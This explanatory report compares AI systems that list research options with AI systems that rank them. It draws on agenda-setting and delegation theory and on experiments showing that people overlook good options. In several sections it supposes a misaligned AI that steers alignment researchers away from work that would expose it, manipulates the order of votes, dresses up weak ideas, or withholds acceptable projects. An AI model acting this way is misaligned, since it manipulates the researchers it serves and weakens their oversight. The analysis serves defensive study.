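# AI that proposes research options and AI that judges them: two ways to influence what gets studied

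## Listing the options and judging them: two steps in choosing research

Choosing research takes two steps, whether a large laboratory spends weeks on it or a doctoral student spends an afternoon. Someone lists possible projects, and then someone compares them and picks which to pursue. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now take part in either step. A language model can write the list from which people choose, or it can rank projects that people have written down.

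A model that ranks a team's research ideas affects which one the team chooses, while a model that lists the options affects which ideas the team compares at all. The team may never learn of a better idea that the model left out of its list. The two uses can still feel much the same, because in both a person asks a model for help and then makes the decision.

The difference matters especially in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Researchers disagree about which problems are most pressing and often lack a simple test of whether an approach has worked, so a great deal depends on which directions they try. AI companies now intend to automate part of the field. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research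 tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also do alignment research. An AI system could then help decide which weaknesses of AI systems people investigate. A system with bad aims might steer people away from the research that would expose it, and a system with good aims might do the same by accident if it kept proposing familiar projects.

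### What counts as an option

Most laboratory studies of decision-making give participants a ready set of choices. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, pointed out that people seldom get such a set in daily life. A traveller who has just missed a train, for example, has to think up ways to spend the next hour. The paper defined an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, meaning something a person could do and is considering doing. A goal is something a person already intends to bring about, and a plan is a sequence of steps a person has committed to. "Study how models deceive their users" could be any of the three, depending on whether a team is considering it, aiming at it or already carrying it out.

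In research, an option is a course of action that a team could choose, usually a project. The option list is the set of options that someone puts before the people who choose. Option generation is producing options for the list, and option evaluation is scoring, ranking or criticising options already on it. This usage differs from that of Kalis and colleagues in one respect. They treat a course of action that nobody has thought of as a possibility, not yet an option. Here it counts as an unlisted option, because the influence of the person or system that writes a list depends partly on what is left off.

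Options come at different levels of detail. Kalis and colleagues describe someone planning a holiday who first chooses between camping, a cruise and a rented cottage, and after choosing the cottage needs a new list of places to rent one. A research team likewise picks a research direction, which is a line of work broad enough to contain several projects, then a project within it, then the experiments. People may write the list at one level and an AI at the next. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a trial of automated alignment researchers in which people chose the problem and the scoring rubric while AI agents designed every experiment. Whether the AI or the people chose the research therefore depends on the level.

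Generating options and judging them also overlap. Kalis and colleagues argue that some judging may already happen while options come to mind, although many psychological models treat evaluation as a separate phase that ends in a choice. People deciding what to do with a free day could do an almost unlimited number of things but consider very few. They do not list standing on their heads, buying seven cans of tomatoes, or buying eight. Anyone who writes a list has therefore already passed over most of the candidates, usually without recording them.

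Kalis and colleagues said that they drew these definitions from conceptual analysis. They had little experimental work to build on, but they cited an early experiment of their own, in which participants' behaviour and brain activity differed depending on whether they chose between options they had thought of themselves or options an experimenter supplied. They took this as a reason for caution in applying results from ready-made choices to situations where people must find their own. The same caution applies to a research team that chooses from an AI's list. They also argued more broadly that a person who does not see a possibility as an option cannot act on it, which does not depend on experimental evidence.

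### Four ways to divide the work

With two steps and two kinds of participant, a team can arrange the choice in four ways.

- People list and people judge. The members of a team brainstorm, discuss what they have and vote.
- People list and AI judges. The team submits its candidate projects, and a model scores, ranks or criticises them.
- AI lists and people judge. A researcher asks a model for ten possible projects and picks one.
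- AI does both. A system proposes projects, selects among them and may go on to run the one it selected.

In practice, people and models share both steps. A researcher may add two ideas to a list that a model wrote, or ask a model to comment on a shortlist that people have already cut. A person who asks a model for "your five best ideas" is asking it to judge ideas as well as generate them, since it has to discard any it ranks sixth or lower. The person still makes the final choice, but without seeing much of the judging that came before it.

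### An example with six projects

Suppose a team can fund one project. Its members list five, whose true values, measured by how much each would advance the field, are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. A sixth project, worth 9, was open to them, but nobody thought of it. The team can only estimate the values of the listed projects when it chooses.

If the members choose the best project on their own list, they get 6, and if they choose the worst, they get 2. The same limits apply if an AI ranks the list. A perfect ranking gets the team 6, which is 2 points more than the average from picking at random but no gain for a team that would have picked that project anyway. A faulty ranking that the team follows without question could lower its result by 4 points, from 6 to 2. However well the AI ranks the list, the team cannot get the project worth 9, which is not on it.

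Now suppose the AI writes the list and people judge it well. If the list includes the project worth 9, the team gets 9, which is 3 points more than the best it could do alone. If the AI offers projects worth 5, 3 and 2, the team judges them faultlessly but gets only 5, less than it would have got from its own list.

| Who lists | Who judges | Worth of the listed projects | Result if the judging is good | Result if the judging is as bad as possible |
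|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| People | AI | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| AI | People | 9, 5, 3 | 9 | 3 |
| AI | People | 5, 3, 2 | 5 | 2 |
| AI | AI | Either of the AI's lists | 9 or 5, depending on the list | 3 or 2, depending on the list |

The team is also less likely to catch a bad list than a bad ranking. If an AI ranks the project worth 6 last, the team can still see it, and the member who proposed it can object. If the list contains only projects worth 5, 3 and 2, nothing on it shows that a project worth 9 or 6 is missing. Someone would have to think of the missing project independently, and people often overlook good options even when they try to list them all.

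In the six-project example, requiring a longer list limits the harm a bad list can do. If the AI must name three projects, the worst it can offer is the projects worth 4, 3 and 2, and a careful judge still picks the 4. If it names only one, it makes the choice itself. This limit exists only because the example has just six projects. Actual research has many weak projects, so a list of any length could consist entirely of them.

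The example also assumes that good judges recognise a project worth 9 when they see it, but research proposals are hard to assess in advance. A team might find that project strange and fund a familiar one worth 5 instead. The more often this happens, the less a good list is worth and the more the result depends on whoever judges. A team can limit its losses from a poor AI list by keeping its own five projects beside the AI's suggestions. With good judging it then gets at least 6, and it gets 9 whenever the AI lists that project, but its members have to spend time writing their own list.

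### Who sets research priorities at the laboratories

By their own accounts, people at OpenAI and Anthropic still choose the research priorities, while AI does a fast-growing share of the work that follows. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When it sorted the output of its coding agents by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. In the same month, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offered a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AI would identify the problem and determine what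 work it required only at the next level up, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, and Anthropic said that Claude had not reached that level in any area it measured.

None of these figures measures how many of a laboratory's candidate projects came from an AI. A person who gives Claude a high-level prompt may have found the idea in a conversation with Claude the day before, and the 26% would not change. OpenAI classified the tokens, or fragments of text, that its agents produced, but a page of project ideas takes up far fewer tokens than the code for one of those projects. A small share of the tokens could therefore contain a large share of the ideas.

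In a study of a wider group of users, Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and to attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, which covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. It made 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Choosing an approach to a coding task is a much smaller matter than choosing a research direction, but the result suggests that an AI can shape a plan while a person remains in charge.

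Anthropic has also tested whether its models can suggest what a researcher should do next. Its staff collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude on an open-ended problem had taken a detour. They showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. Because the staff had picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, the percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, and Anthropic did not claim that they do. The rise between models is more informative, although it depends on one Claude model's judgements of others. In the same June report, Anthropic said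 that large gaps remained in Claude's ability to choose goals.

The most recent outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dated 5 November 2026, for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a reply that appeared in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder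 Sam McCandlish said he understood METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This assessment supports the companies' accounts, but outsiders can check little of it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the available evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

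If people keep choosing the direction of research, each choice will govern more work than before. Anthropic argues that researchers who spend most of their time setting direction, with Claude handling the rest, steer far more research per person. Leaving an option off their list then has a larger effect too. Researchers can't avoid choosing by running every idea, because experiments use computing power even when they take little human time. Raj reported that in one sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development.

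Anthropic also considered the objection that choosing problems is the most important part of research. It answered that most AI progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That answer is strongest where a test quickly shows whether a change has helped. Much of alignment research has no such test, so a team working through a list of weak projects may take a long time to learn that they are weak.

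## What theory predicts when AI writes the list and when AI ranks it

Economists and political scientists have long modelled situations in which a proposer decides which options a chooser gets to consider, as in school budgets, company mergers and committee votes. An AI that lists research projects is a proposer in this sense. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, argues that a system that proposes the menu of options can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. How much authority it gains depends largely on what the choosers can do instead and on how well they judge the options they see.

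### The limits on a biased ranker

In the six-project example, the team could lose at most 4 points to a biased ranker, which is the gap between the best and worst projects on its list. The gap is small if people list projects of similar value. If project values follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five projects drawn at random differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average.

Because the team knows its own projects, a ranker can hardly put the worst one first without arousing suspicion. *Friend or Foe* (2025), a theoretical paper on delegating to an AI whose alignment is unknown, has a similar restriction. The AI in its model knows the truth and aims either to help or to hurt the person it advises. A hostile AI may lie, but the person will detect it if its report falls outside the range they consider admissible. By the same reasoning, a biased ranker can do the most damage among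 projects whose merits the team is unsure of.

A ranker has more influence if it also cuts the list. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) analyses an algorithm that shows a person its top few items from a larger set. The person picks one of these and cannot see the rest. If the algorithm shows two items, and it and the person are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, together they are more likely to pick the best item than either is alone.

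Suppose there are three projects, and each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. The AI and the person each pick the best project 57% of the time when working alone. If the AI strikes out the project it ranks last and the person chooses between the other two, the person picks the best one 60% of the time. In 20% of all cases, the person correctly picks a project the AI ranked second, and in 17% the person wrongly overrules the AI's correct first choice. But if the person starts from the AI's order and adds their own mistakes to it, success falls to 48%. Donahue and colleagues call this anchoring, and they found that it always made the person and the algorithm together do worse than the algorithm alone. People who want to benefit from an AI's shortlist therefore need to form their own view before they see the AI's order.

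### One offer and a fallback

The classic model of a biased proposer comes from local government. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget takes effect. The official wants the largest budget that will pass, and may sincerely believe that schools deserve the money.

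The same logic applies to a team that asks an AI for one project. Suppose the team would ideally spend 50 days of computing time, and likes a project less the further it is from 50 days. The AI has a bias towards large projects. If the team rejects the AI's proposal, it will continue an existing 30-day project. The team will accept anything between 30 and 70 days, since 30 and 70 are equally far from 50, so the AI proposes 70. With a fallback of 10 days, the AI could propose 90. With a fallback of 50 days, it could not get the team to accept anything larger.

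In each case the team ends up no better or worse off than if it had refused, although a 50-day project would have suited it perfectly. If the team judges soundly, the right to refuse protects it from a loss with any proposer and any list, but does not secure a gain.

Romer and Rosenthal's main finding was that a worse fallback gives the proposer more power. For example, if a highway department proposes replacing an old bridge, voters will agree to spend more on the new one when the old one is in worse condition. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where the law tied each school district's fallback budget to its spending in 1916. Their model implied that districts that had spent little in 1916 would now spend more, other things being equal. A research team with no ideas is like voters with a bridge in bad condition. If the team writes its own list first, it improves its fallback even if it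 never chooses from that list, and an AI would have to offer something better to win its agreement.

In the model, the proposer knows exactly what voters will accept and faces no competition. An AI would have to guess what a team will accept, and the team can ask a second model or a colleague for other ideas. Romer and Rosenthal attributed the proposer's power to barriers that keep rival proposals out, but left open how much competition between proposers would reduce it.

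### Projects that only the proposer can see

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know that smaller budgets exist, but a research team often does not know which other projects the AI could have proposed. Armstrong and Vickers (2008) studied this situation in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, with merger policy as their original case. A company proposes one of several mergers it could make, and the regulator can examine that merger but cannot see the others. The regulator can only announce in advance which kinds of merger it will permit.

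*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance* gives a numerical example of what such a rule can achieve. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the agent, who proposes projects, and 10 to the principal, who approves them. Project B is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the principal, but it is available only 70% of the time. If the principal accepts any project that benefits it, the agent always proposes A and the principal gets 10. If the principal accepts only projects worth 100 to it, the agent proposes B whenever it can. The principal then gets nothing 30% of the time but averages 70. Refusing A gives the principal a higher average as long as B is available more than 10% of the time.

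Armstrong and Vickers showed that this holds generally in their model. If the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that it would gain from. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worth having, and doing so may push the agent towards one that is worth much more. Under certain conditions on the probabilities, the principal should also permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

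In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) proved that a principal that leaves a search to an agent can set a simple minimum standard and still get, on average, at least half of what it would get by examining the same number of candidates itself. This holds however far the agent's interests differ from the principal's. If their interests are unrelated, the guarantee rises to about 63%.

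Suppose that projects are worth anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability and that an AI picks one for reasons unrelated to the team's. With no minimum standard, the team gets 50 on average. If the AI has examined ten projects and the team accepts nothing worth less than 72, the team averages 83, because the AI can nearly always find a project that passes. Always getting the best of the ten would average 91. But if the AI has examined only two projects, the same standard gives the team 41, because often neither passes and the team gets nothing. Kleinberg and Kleinberg therefore emphasise that the team needs to know how many projects the AI considered. Someone who asks a model for an idea usually has no reliable way to find out.

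In the example, even an AI with the wrong preferences can be worth using. If the team could examine only two projects itself, the better one would be worth 67 on average, less than the 83 it gets from an AI that searches through ten. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues more generally that it may be worth delegating to a somewhat misaligned but very capable agent if the agent can reach better problems.

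Two further assumptions matter. The agent must prefer an acceptable project to none, so an AI that aimed to prevent useful work could defeat a minimum standard by never proposing anything that meets it. The principal must also stick to its rule. Once the agent claims that only A is available, the principal would rather take 10 than nothing, so an agent that expects the principal to give in will always hide B. A team with its own projects to work on would find it easier to keep refusing.

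### Majority votes on a list

Groups face an additional problem, because the order of their votes can determine the result. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, studied majority votes on options that differ in several respects, as research projects differ in cost, risk and subject. He proved that under weak conditions a series of majority votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore bring the group to virtually any outcome, including one that every voter likes less than some available alternative.

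Three researchers and four projects are enough to show this. The projects are P, Q, R and a weaker version of Q.

- Ana's order of preference is P, Q, weak Q, R.
- Ben's is Q, weak Q, R, P.
- Chloe's is R, P, Q, weak Q.

An AI that arranges the meeting starts by putting Q against P, and P wins with the votes of Ana and Chloe. It then puts P against R, and R wins with the votes of Ben and Chloe. Finally, it puts R against weak Q, and weak Q wins with the votes of Ana and Ben. The group has chosen weak Q, although all three members prefer Q to it.

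This result does not apply to one person choosing from a list. If Ana chose alone, she would end up with P regardless of the order in which she compared the projects, because her preferences do not run in a circle. In a group, the AI's power would come from arranging the votes, and it could have this power even if people had written and judged every option.

The agenda-setter may well have less control in practice than in the example, where the researchers vote for their favourite in each pair without thinking ahead. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, much of the theory holds that strategic voting greatly reduces the agenda-setter's power, although the paper finds more power once it allows for the kinds of agenda that legislatures actually use. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, showed that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre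 of its members' views than away from it. A team can also avoid the problem by having every member rank the whole list at once, which leaves no order of votes to arrange.

### What a longer list is worth

Even an honest, unbiased AI can influence the choice by listing more projects than people would, because a longer list is more likely to contain an excellent one. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

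Suppose each project's value is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution, so the average project is worth 0 and a project worth 1 is better than about 84% of the others. The best of *n* projects is worth less than some value only if all *n* of them are. If F is the probability that one project falls below that value, the probability that all of them do is F to the power *n*. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, shows how to use this formula to calculate the average value of the best project. That average is 1.16 for 5 projects and 1.54 for 10, and the same formula gives 2.51 for 100. Returns diminish quickly, because going from 5 projects to 10 adds 0.38, while the next ninety projects add only 0.97.

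These figures are for a team that can recognise the best project. Suppose instead that the team sees only an estimate of each project's value, equal to the true value plus a random error with standard deviation *s*. The estimates have a standard deviation of √(1+s²), so the highest of 100 averages 2.51 × √(1+s²). Because high estimates are partly due to error, a project's true value is on average its estimate divided by 1+s². The project the team chooses is therefore worth 2.51/√(1+s²) on average.

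If the errors are as large as the real differences between projects (*s* = 1), the result is 2.51/1.41, or 1.77. If the errors are three times as large (*s* = 3), it is 2.51/3.16, or 0.79. A team that judges 100 projects this badly does worse than a team that judges 5 projects perfectly, which gets 1.16.

The calculation also treats the ideas as unrelated. An AI might write 100 variations on one approach, and if the approach fails, they will all be worth little. Suppose their values have a correlation of 0.8. Then 80% of the variance in each idea's value comes from a part that all 100 ideas share, and 20% comes from a part of its own. The team's choice affects only the second part, which has a standard deviation of √0.2, or 0.447. Even with perfect judging, the best idea is therefore worth 0.447 × 2.51, or 1.12, slightly less than the best of 5 unrelated ideas.

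| List | Perfect judging | Errors as large as the real differences (*s* = 1) | Errors three times as large (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unrelated ideas | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 unrelated ideas | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 100 unrelated ideas | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |
| 100 ideas correlated at 0.8 | 1.12 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The correlation of 0.8 is only an illustration. Comparisons of AI and human ideas have measured how similar the ideas are, but similar ideas can still differ in value. The calculation also suggests that a team should combine lists from different sources. If people add 5 unrelated ideas to the AI's 100 correlated ones, and ideas from both sources are equally good on average, the best idea is worth about 1.6 with perfect judging, compared with less than 1.2 from either list alone.

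With judging of equal quality, 100 unrelated ideas always beat 5. But a team with limited time cannot read 100 proposals as carefully as 5. Suppose it has 100 hours, one hour spent on a proposal gives an estimate with *s* = 3, and the variance of the error falls in proportion to the hours spent. Reading 100 proposals for an hour each gives 0.79, and reading 5 for twenty hours each gives 0.97. Reading about 15 gives 1.13, close to the best the team can do if it divides its time equally. It can do better by skimming a longer list and then reading the most promising proposals closely.

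### The optimizer's curse

A team that picks the project with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this happens even if each estimate is right on average, because the highest estimate is likely to have a large error in its favour. In their example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the team is disappointed by 0.85 on average. With ten options, the average disappointment grows to 1.54. This equals the value of the best of ten projects above, but here it comes entirely from estimation error.

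The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, they originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader pointed out a mistake in their simulation. The chooser in this example picks the best option 73% of the time.

This weakens the protection that a fallback provides. When the team judges 100 projects with errors three times as large as the real differences between them, its favourite appears to be worth 7.9 on average but is really worth 0.79. If the team's fallback is worth 1, it will give up the fallback for a worse project, even though nobody has tried to mislead it.

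Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically by combining each one with what the chooser already believed about projects of that kind. In this example the team would divide its estimates by 10, see that its favourite was probably worth about 0.79, and keep the fallback. The correction can change the order of the estimates only if some are less reliable than others. A familiar project with an estimate of 1.5 and *s* = 0.5 falls to 1.2, while an unusual one with an estimate of 2.5 and *s* = 2 falls to 0.5. The correction therefore counts against unusual research ideas, which are often the hardest to assess. Ben-Haim also asks where a chooser would get the probabilities the correction requires.

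### Options written to look good

Adding options to a list can't hurt a chooser who judges perfectly, because that chooser can ignore them. But extra options can lead a chooser who makes mistakes to a worse choice if the descriptions make those options sound better than they are.

Suppose a team understands its own 5 ideas well and judges them with *s* = 0.5. The idea it picks is worth 1.04 on average. An AI then adds 100 unrelated ideas that are just as good on average, but their descriptions vary so much in how convincing they sound that the team judges them with *s* = 3. On average, the best-looking AI idea seems to be worth 7.9, and the team's own best-looking idea seems to be worth 1.3. If the team takes these estimates at face value, it will nearly always choose the AI's idea and get about 0.79 on average, roughly a quarter less than it got from its own list.

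This can happen without the AI intending it, whenever developers have trained a model to write text that people rate highly and how well an idea is written up has little to do with how good it is. If the AI makes all its ideas look equally good, the team can do no better than choose among them at random, and gets 0 on average. An AI that put the most effort into presenting its weakest ideas could push the average below 0.

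A team that discounted the AI's ideas heavily, and its own ideas only slightly, would still benefit from the longer list. But it would need to know how misleading the AI's descriptions were, and it could learn this only by comparing past proposals with how the projects turned out, which takes a long time in alignment research. A rival advocate could help sooner. The paper *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by the economists Dewatripont and Tirole, who argued in 1999 that advocates supply selective information but that competition between opposing advocates limits this.

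### Which step matters more

Whether a team gains more from a longer list or from better judging depends on how good its judgement already is. With 5 unrelated ideas and judging errors as large as the real differences between projects, the starting value is 0.82. Perfect judging would raise this to 1.16, while a list of 100 unrelated ideas, judged no better than before, would raise it to 1.77. With errors three times as large as the real differences, the starting value is 0.37. Perfect judging again gives 1.16, but the longer list gives only 0.79. The two are equally useful when errors are about 1.9 times as large as the real differences (*s* ≈ 1.9).

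The advantage of a longer list also depends on the ideas being different from each other. With *s* = 1, replacing 5 unrelated ideas with 100 that are correlated at 0.8 lowers the result from 0.82 to 0.46. A longer list can also make up for lower average quality. With perfect judging, 100 unrelated AI ideas would still beat 5 human ones even if the AI ideas were up to 1.35 standard deviations worse on average.

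A biased AI that writes the list can leave the team with nothing better than its fallback, so it can do the most harm to a team with no projects of its own and no other source of ideas. A biased AI that ranks the list can do the most harm when the projects differ greatly and the team follows the ranking without question. Teams are more likely to do so when the list is long. A team that receives 100 ideas may ask an AI to pick the best 5 and read only those, so the AI decides which ideas people see.

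## Experiments on options that nobody lists

In the six-project example, the team could have chosen the project worth 9, but nobody thought of it. Experiments can show how often people leave out good options and whether they realise it. Evidence that good options are often missing is enough to show that they go unchosen, because a team can't choose an option that nobody lists. Whether people realise it also matters, because a team that suspected a gap would keep looking. Psychologists use the term omission neglect for people's tendency to overlook or underrate what a list leaves out.

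### The parking problem

The most detailed evidence on the first claim concerns a parking shortage at the University of Oklahoma. Charles Gettys, a psychologist there, led six years of research for the US Office of Naval Research on what people do before they choose. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes how his group asked students to act as student representatives on the university's parking committee. The students wrote down every action that came to mind, good or bad, and took as long as they liked.

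The number of ideas a person writes is a poor measure of how good the list is, because several may be versions of one idea. The researchers therefore pooled all the answers and arranged them in a tree. Each limb was a general approach, such as building new facilities, and each branch was a version of it, such as a high-rise car park. Other participants judged which actions were feasible, and another group estimated how much good each feasible action would do (its utility), with the best action scoring 100.

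The researchers scored each participant by adding up the utilities of that person's ideas, starting with the best, and comparing the running total with the total for the same number of best ideas in the whole tree. Someone whose three best ideas scored 77.5, 60 and 50 would have 187.5 points after three ideas, against 237.5 for the three best in the tree. The tree contains only ideas the participants thought of, so its total is a minimum estimate of what was possible.

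The typical participant listed 11.2 actions. About 4.4 of them had a positive utility, and about 2.5 scored above 45, which Gettys took as good enough for serious consideration. The tree contained 25 actions above that mark. Gettys chose 45 because it lay near the middle of the range, and reported that other cut-offs led to similar conclusions. Participants rarely named even the very best actions:

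| Action | Utility | Share of participants who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and campus transport systems | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Put more small-car spaces in student car parks | 60 | 7% |
| Have employees park at a more distant site and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town and bring students in by shuttle | 57.5 | 3% |
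| Cut the price of parking stickers for carpools | 55 | 10% |
| Advertise the advantages of bicycles and motorcycles | 55 | 7% |
| Offer more afternoon and evening courses | 51 | 10% |
| Let students use some of the university's service-vehicle spaces | 50 | 3% |
| Use extra areas around fraternities for overflow | 50 | 10% |

Participants named an average of 1.2 of the ten best actions, which is the sum of the last column. Half of that comes from the high-rise car park, an idea that the student newspaper was publicizing heavily at the time. The shares are all close to multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that there were about 30 participants and that 3% means one person. The differences between 3%, 7% and 10% therefore mean little, but nine of the ten best actions clearly occurred to very few people.

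If the university could carry out only one action, the count of missing actions exaggerates the loss. A participant who listed the high-rise car park had an option worth 77.5, compared with 100 for the best in the tree. Someone who missed both of the top two had nothing better than 60. But a university can take several steps to improve parking at once, and each missing action then adds to the loss. Likewise, the number of missing options is a better measure of the loss for a funder with money for twenty projects than for a research group with money for one.

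The students might not have been trying, so the researchers ran the problem again and offered some participants bonuses. Members of one group could earn up to $1 for each action, depending on its quality. Members of a second group earned 50 cents per action. A third group got no bonus and was only told to avoid frivolous ideas and minor variations. The first group scored about the same as the third, and the second did somewhat better, but all three performed at roughly the level of the original participants. Typical participants again produced two or three good actions. The scores barely changed when parking experts, instead of students, estimated the utilities.

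These results have limits. Most participants were undergraduates at one university, and the group used the same two problems repeatedly. The second problem, finding somewhere to live for a penniless Canadian friend who was not allowed to work, gave very similar results. The utilities are people's opinions of actions that nobody tried. Gettys invited sceptical researchers to repeat the work with other tasks, since his group might share some of the biases it attributed to its participants.

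In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) similarly reported that decision makers identified fewer than half of their alternatives, and that the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they listed. If that holds, a person's list is in effect a random sample of the available options. By the formula in the previous section, someone who lists only 5 of 10 unrelated projects then loses about a quarter of what the full list would have given on average, even with perfect judging.

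### Why good options stay unlisted

People may miss an option because they never knew about it, or because they fail to connect it to something they do know. Gettys's group tested this with another parking experiment. Only 10% of participants had suggested painting the lines closer together to take advantage of smaller cars, although almost everyone has used a similar idea to squeeze one more book onto a full shelf.

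Once participants said they had no more ideas, the researchers gave them hints. One group received general strategies, such as finding more parking without building anything. The other received specific examples of the same strategies, such as painting the lines closer together. Participants given general strategies had found an average of 4.0 of the six limbs before the hints, and they found another 1.7 afterward. Those given specific examples had found 3.1 and added only 0.5. Most of their new ideas were small elaborations of the examples.

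The first group evidently knew enough to produce the missing solutions a few minutes after giving up. A research team may be in the same position if a useful method is standard in a neighbouring field and nobody on the team has thought of applying it. A general prompt from an AI, such as "what could we learn without training a new model?", might help the team find more directions than a finished project proposal would, although the participants in these experiments weren't listing research options.

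Coming back to the problem later did little to widen the search. Participants who returned after a week found 0.9 new limbs on average, and most of their new ideas elaborated on their earlier ones. In another experiment, one group learned strategies for analysing shortages and practised them on a problem about starvation in India before returning to the parking problem. This group found 1.5 new limbs, compared with 0.7 for people who simply came back and 1.0 for people who had spent the time memorising their earlier answers, though the difference between the trained and memorising groups could have been due to chance. Training did change which approaches people explored. The trained group produced 37 additional ideas about alternative transport and 34 about building more parking, compared with 72 and 58 from people who simply came back, and put more effort into approaches such as reducing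 the number of people who needed to park.

A first idea from someone else can also steer the rest of the list. In an earlier experiment, Gettys's group gave participants clues about an unknown place: people stayed there only briefly, it had unusual smells, and it opened only during business hours. Participants who first saw "bakery" were more likely to propose a restaurant or a flower shop, while those who first saw "dump" were more likely to propose a chemical plant or a sewage works. A suggestion that fitted the interpretation most people would have reached anyway changed their lists little, but one that fitted a rare interpretation led them to list many more ideas of that kind and fewer of the usual kind. An unusual suggestion could therefore broaden a team's list or pull it away from sound but ordinary ideas. The bias almost disappeared in participants who, when asked, managed to find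 an explanation that fitted the clues for a different reason.

### Objectives that people overlook

People think of options partly by thinking about what they want, so a team that forgets one of its aims may also miss the projects that would serve it. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested how well people can list their own objectives for decisions that matter to them. In their first study, 62 MBA students wrote down what had mattered, or would matter, in choosing a business school. They then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of 28 and matched the ticked items to what they had written.

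The students had written 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing on their own lists. One in ten had left out the objective they later ranked most important, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five.

People might rate an objective more highly because they remember thinking of it themselves. So in a second study, 70 executive MBA students first marked their ten most important objectives, and about a week later the researchers emailed them to ask for a ranking of the ten. This time 35% had originally omitted their most important objective. Among the top ten, the average rank was 5.8 for overlooked objectives and 5.1 for those that participants had thought of themselves.

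The third study followed 28 students who were choosing summer internships. They had a week to think about their objectives, got a reminder halfway through and could ask other people for advice. Even so, they produced an average of 6.8 objectives themselves and then recognised another 7.9 on the master list. On a nine-point scale of importance, they rated the overlooked objectives 6.8 and their own 7.4.

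People may tick objectives too freely, because a printed list can make a minor aim look relevant and ticking a box takes less effort than thinking of something. The researchers partly addressed this. When the internship students rated their objectives, they also rated one that no participant had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it scored only 2.9. But this objective had not been on the master list, so its low score shows that people rated with some care, not whether they had ticked too freely. The high ratings for overlooked objectives are better evidence that those objectives mattered. Bond and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that forgetting objectives leads to worse decisions.

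They reported a business case with more at stake. In the 1990s the disc-drive maker Seagate bought about a dozen software companies and had to merge them into one organisation. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them on subjects such as customers and shareholders, and sent each of them a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives. Each executive had supplied 14 on average, only one had supplied more than half, and no more than nine of them had named the same objective. The executives agreed that the combined list expressed what the company wanted.

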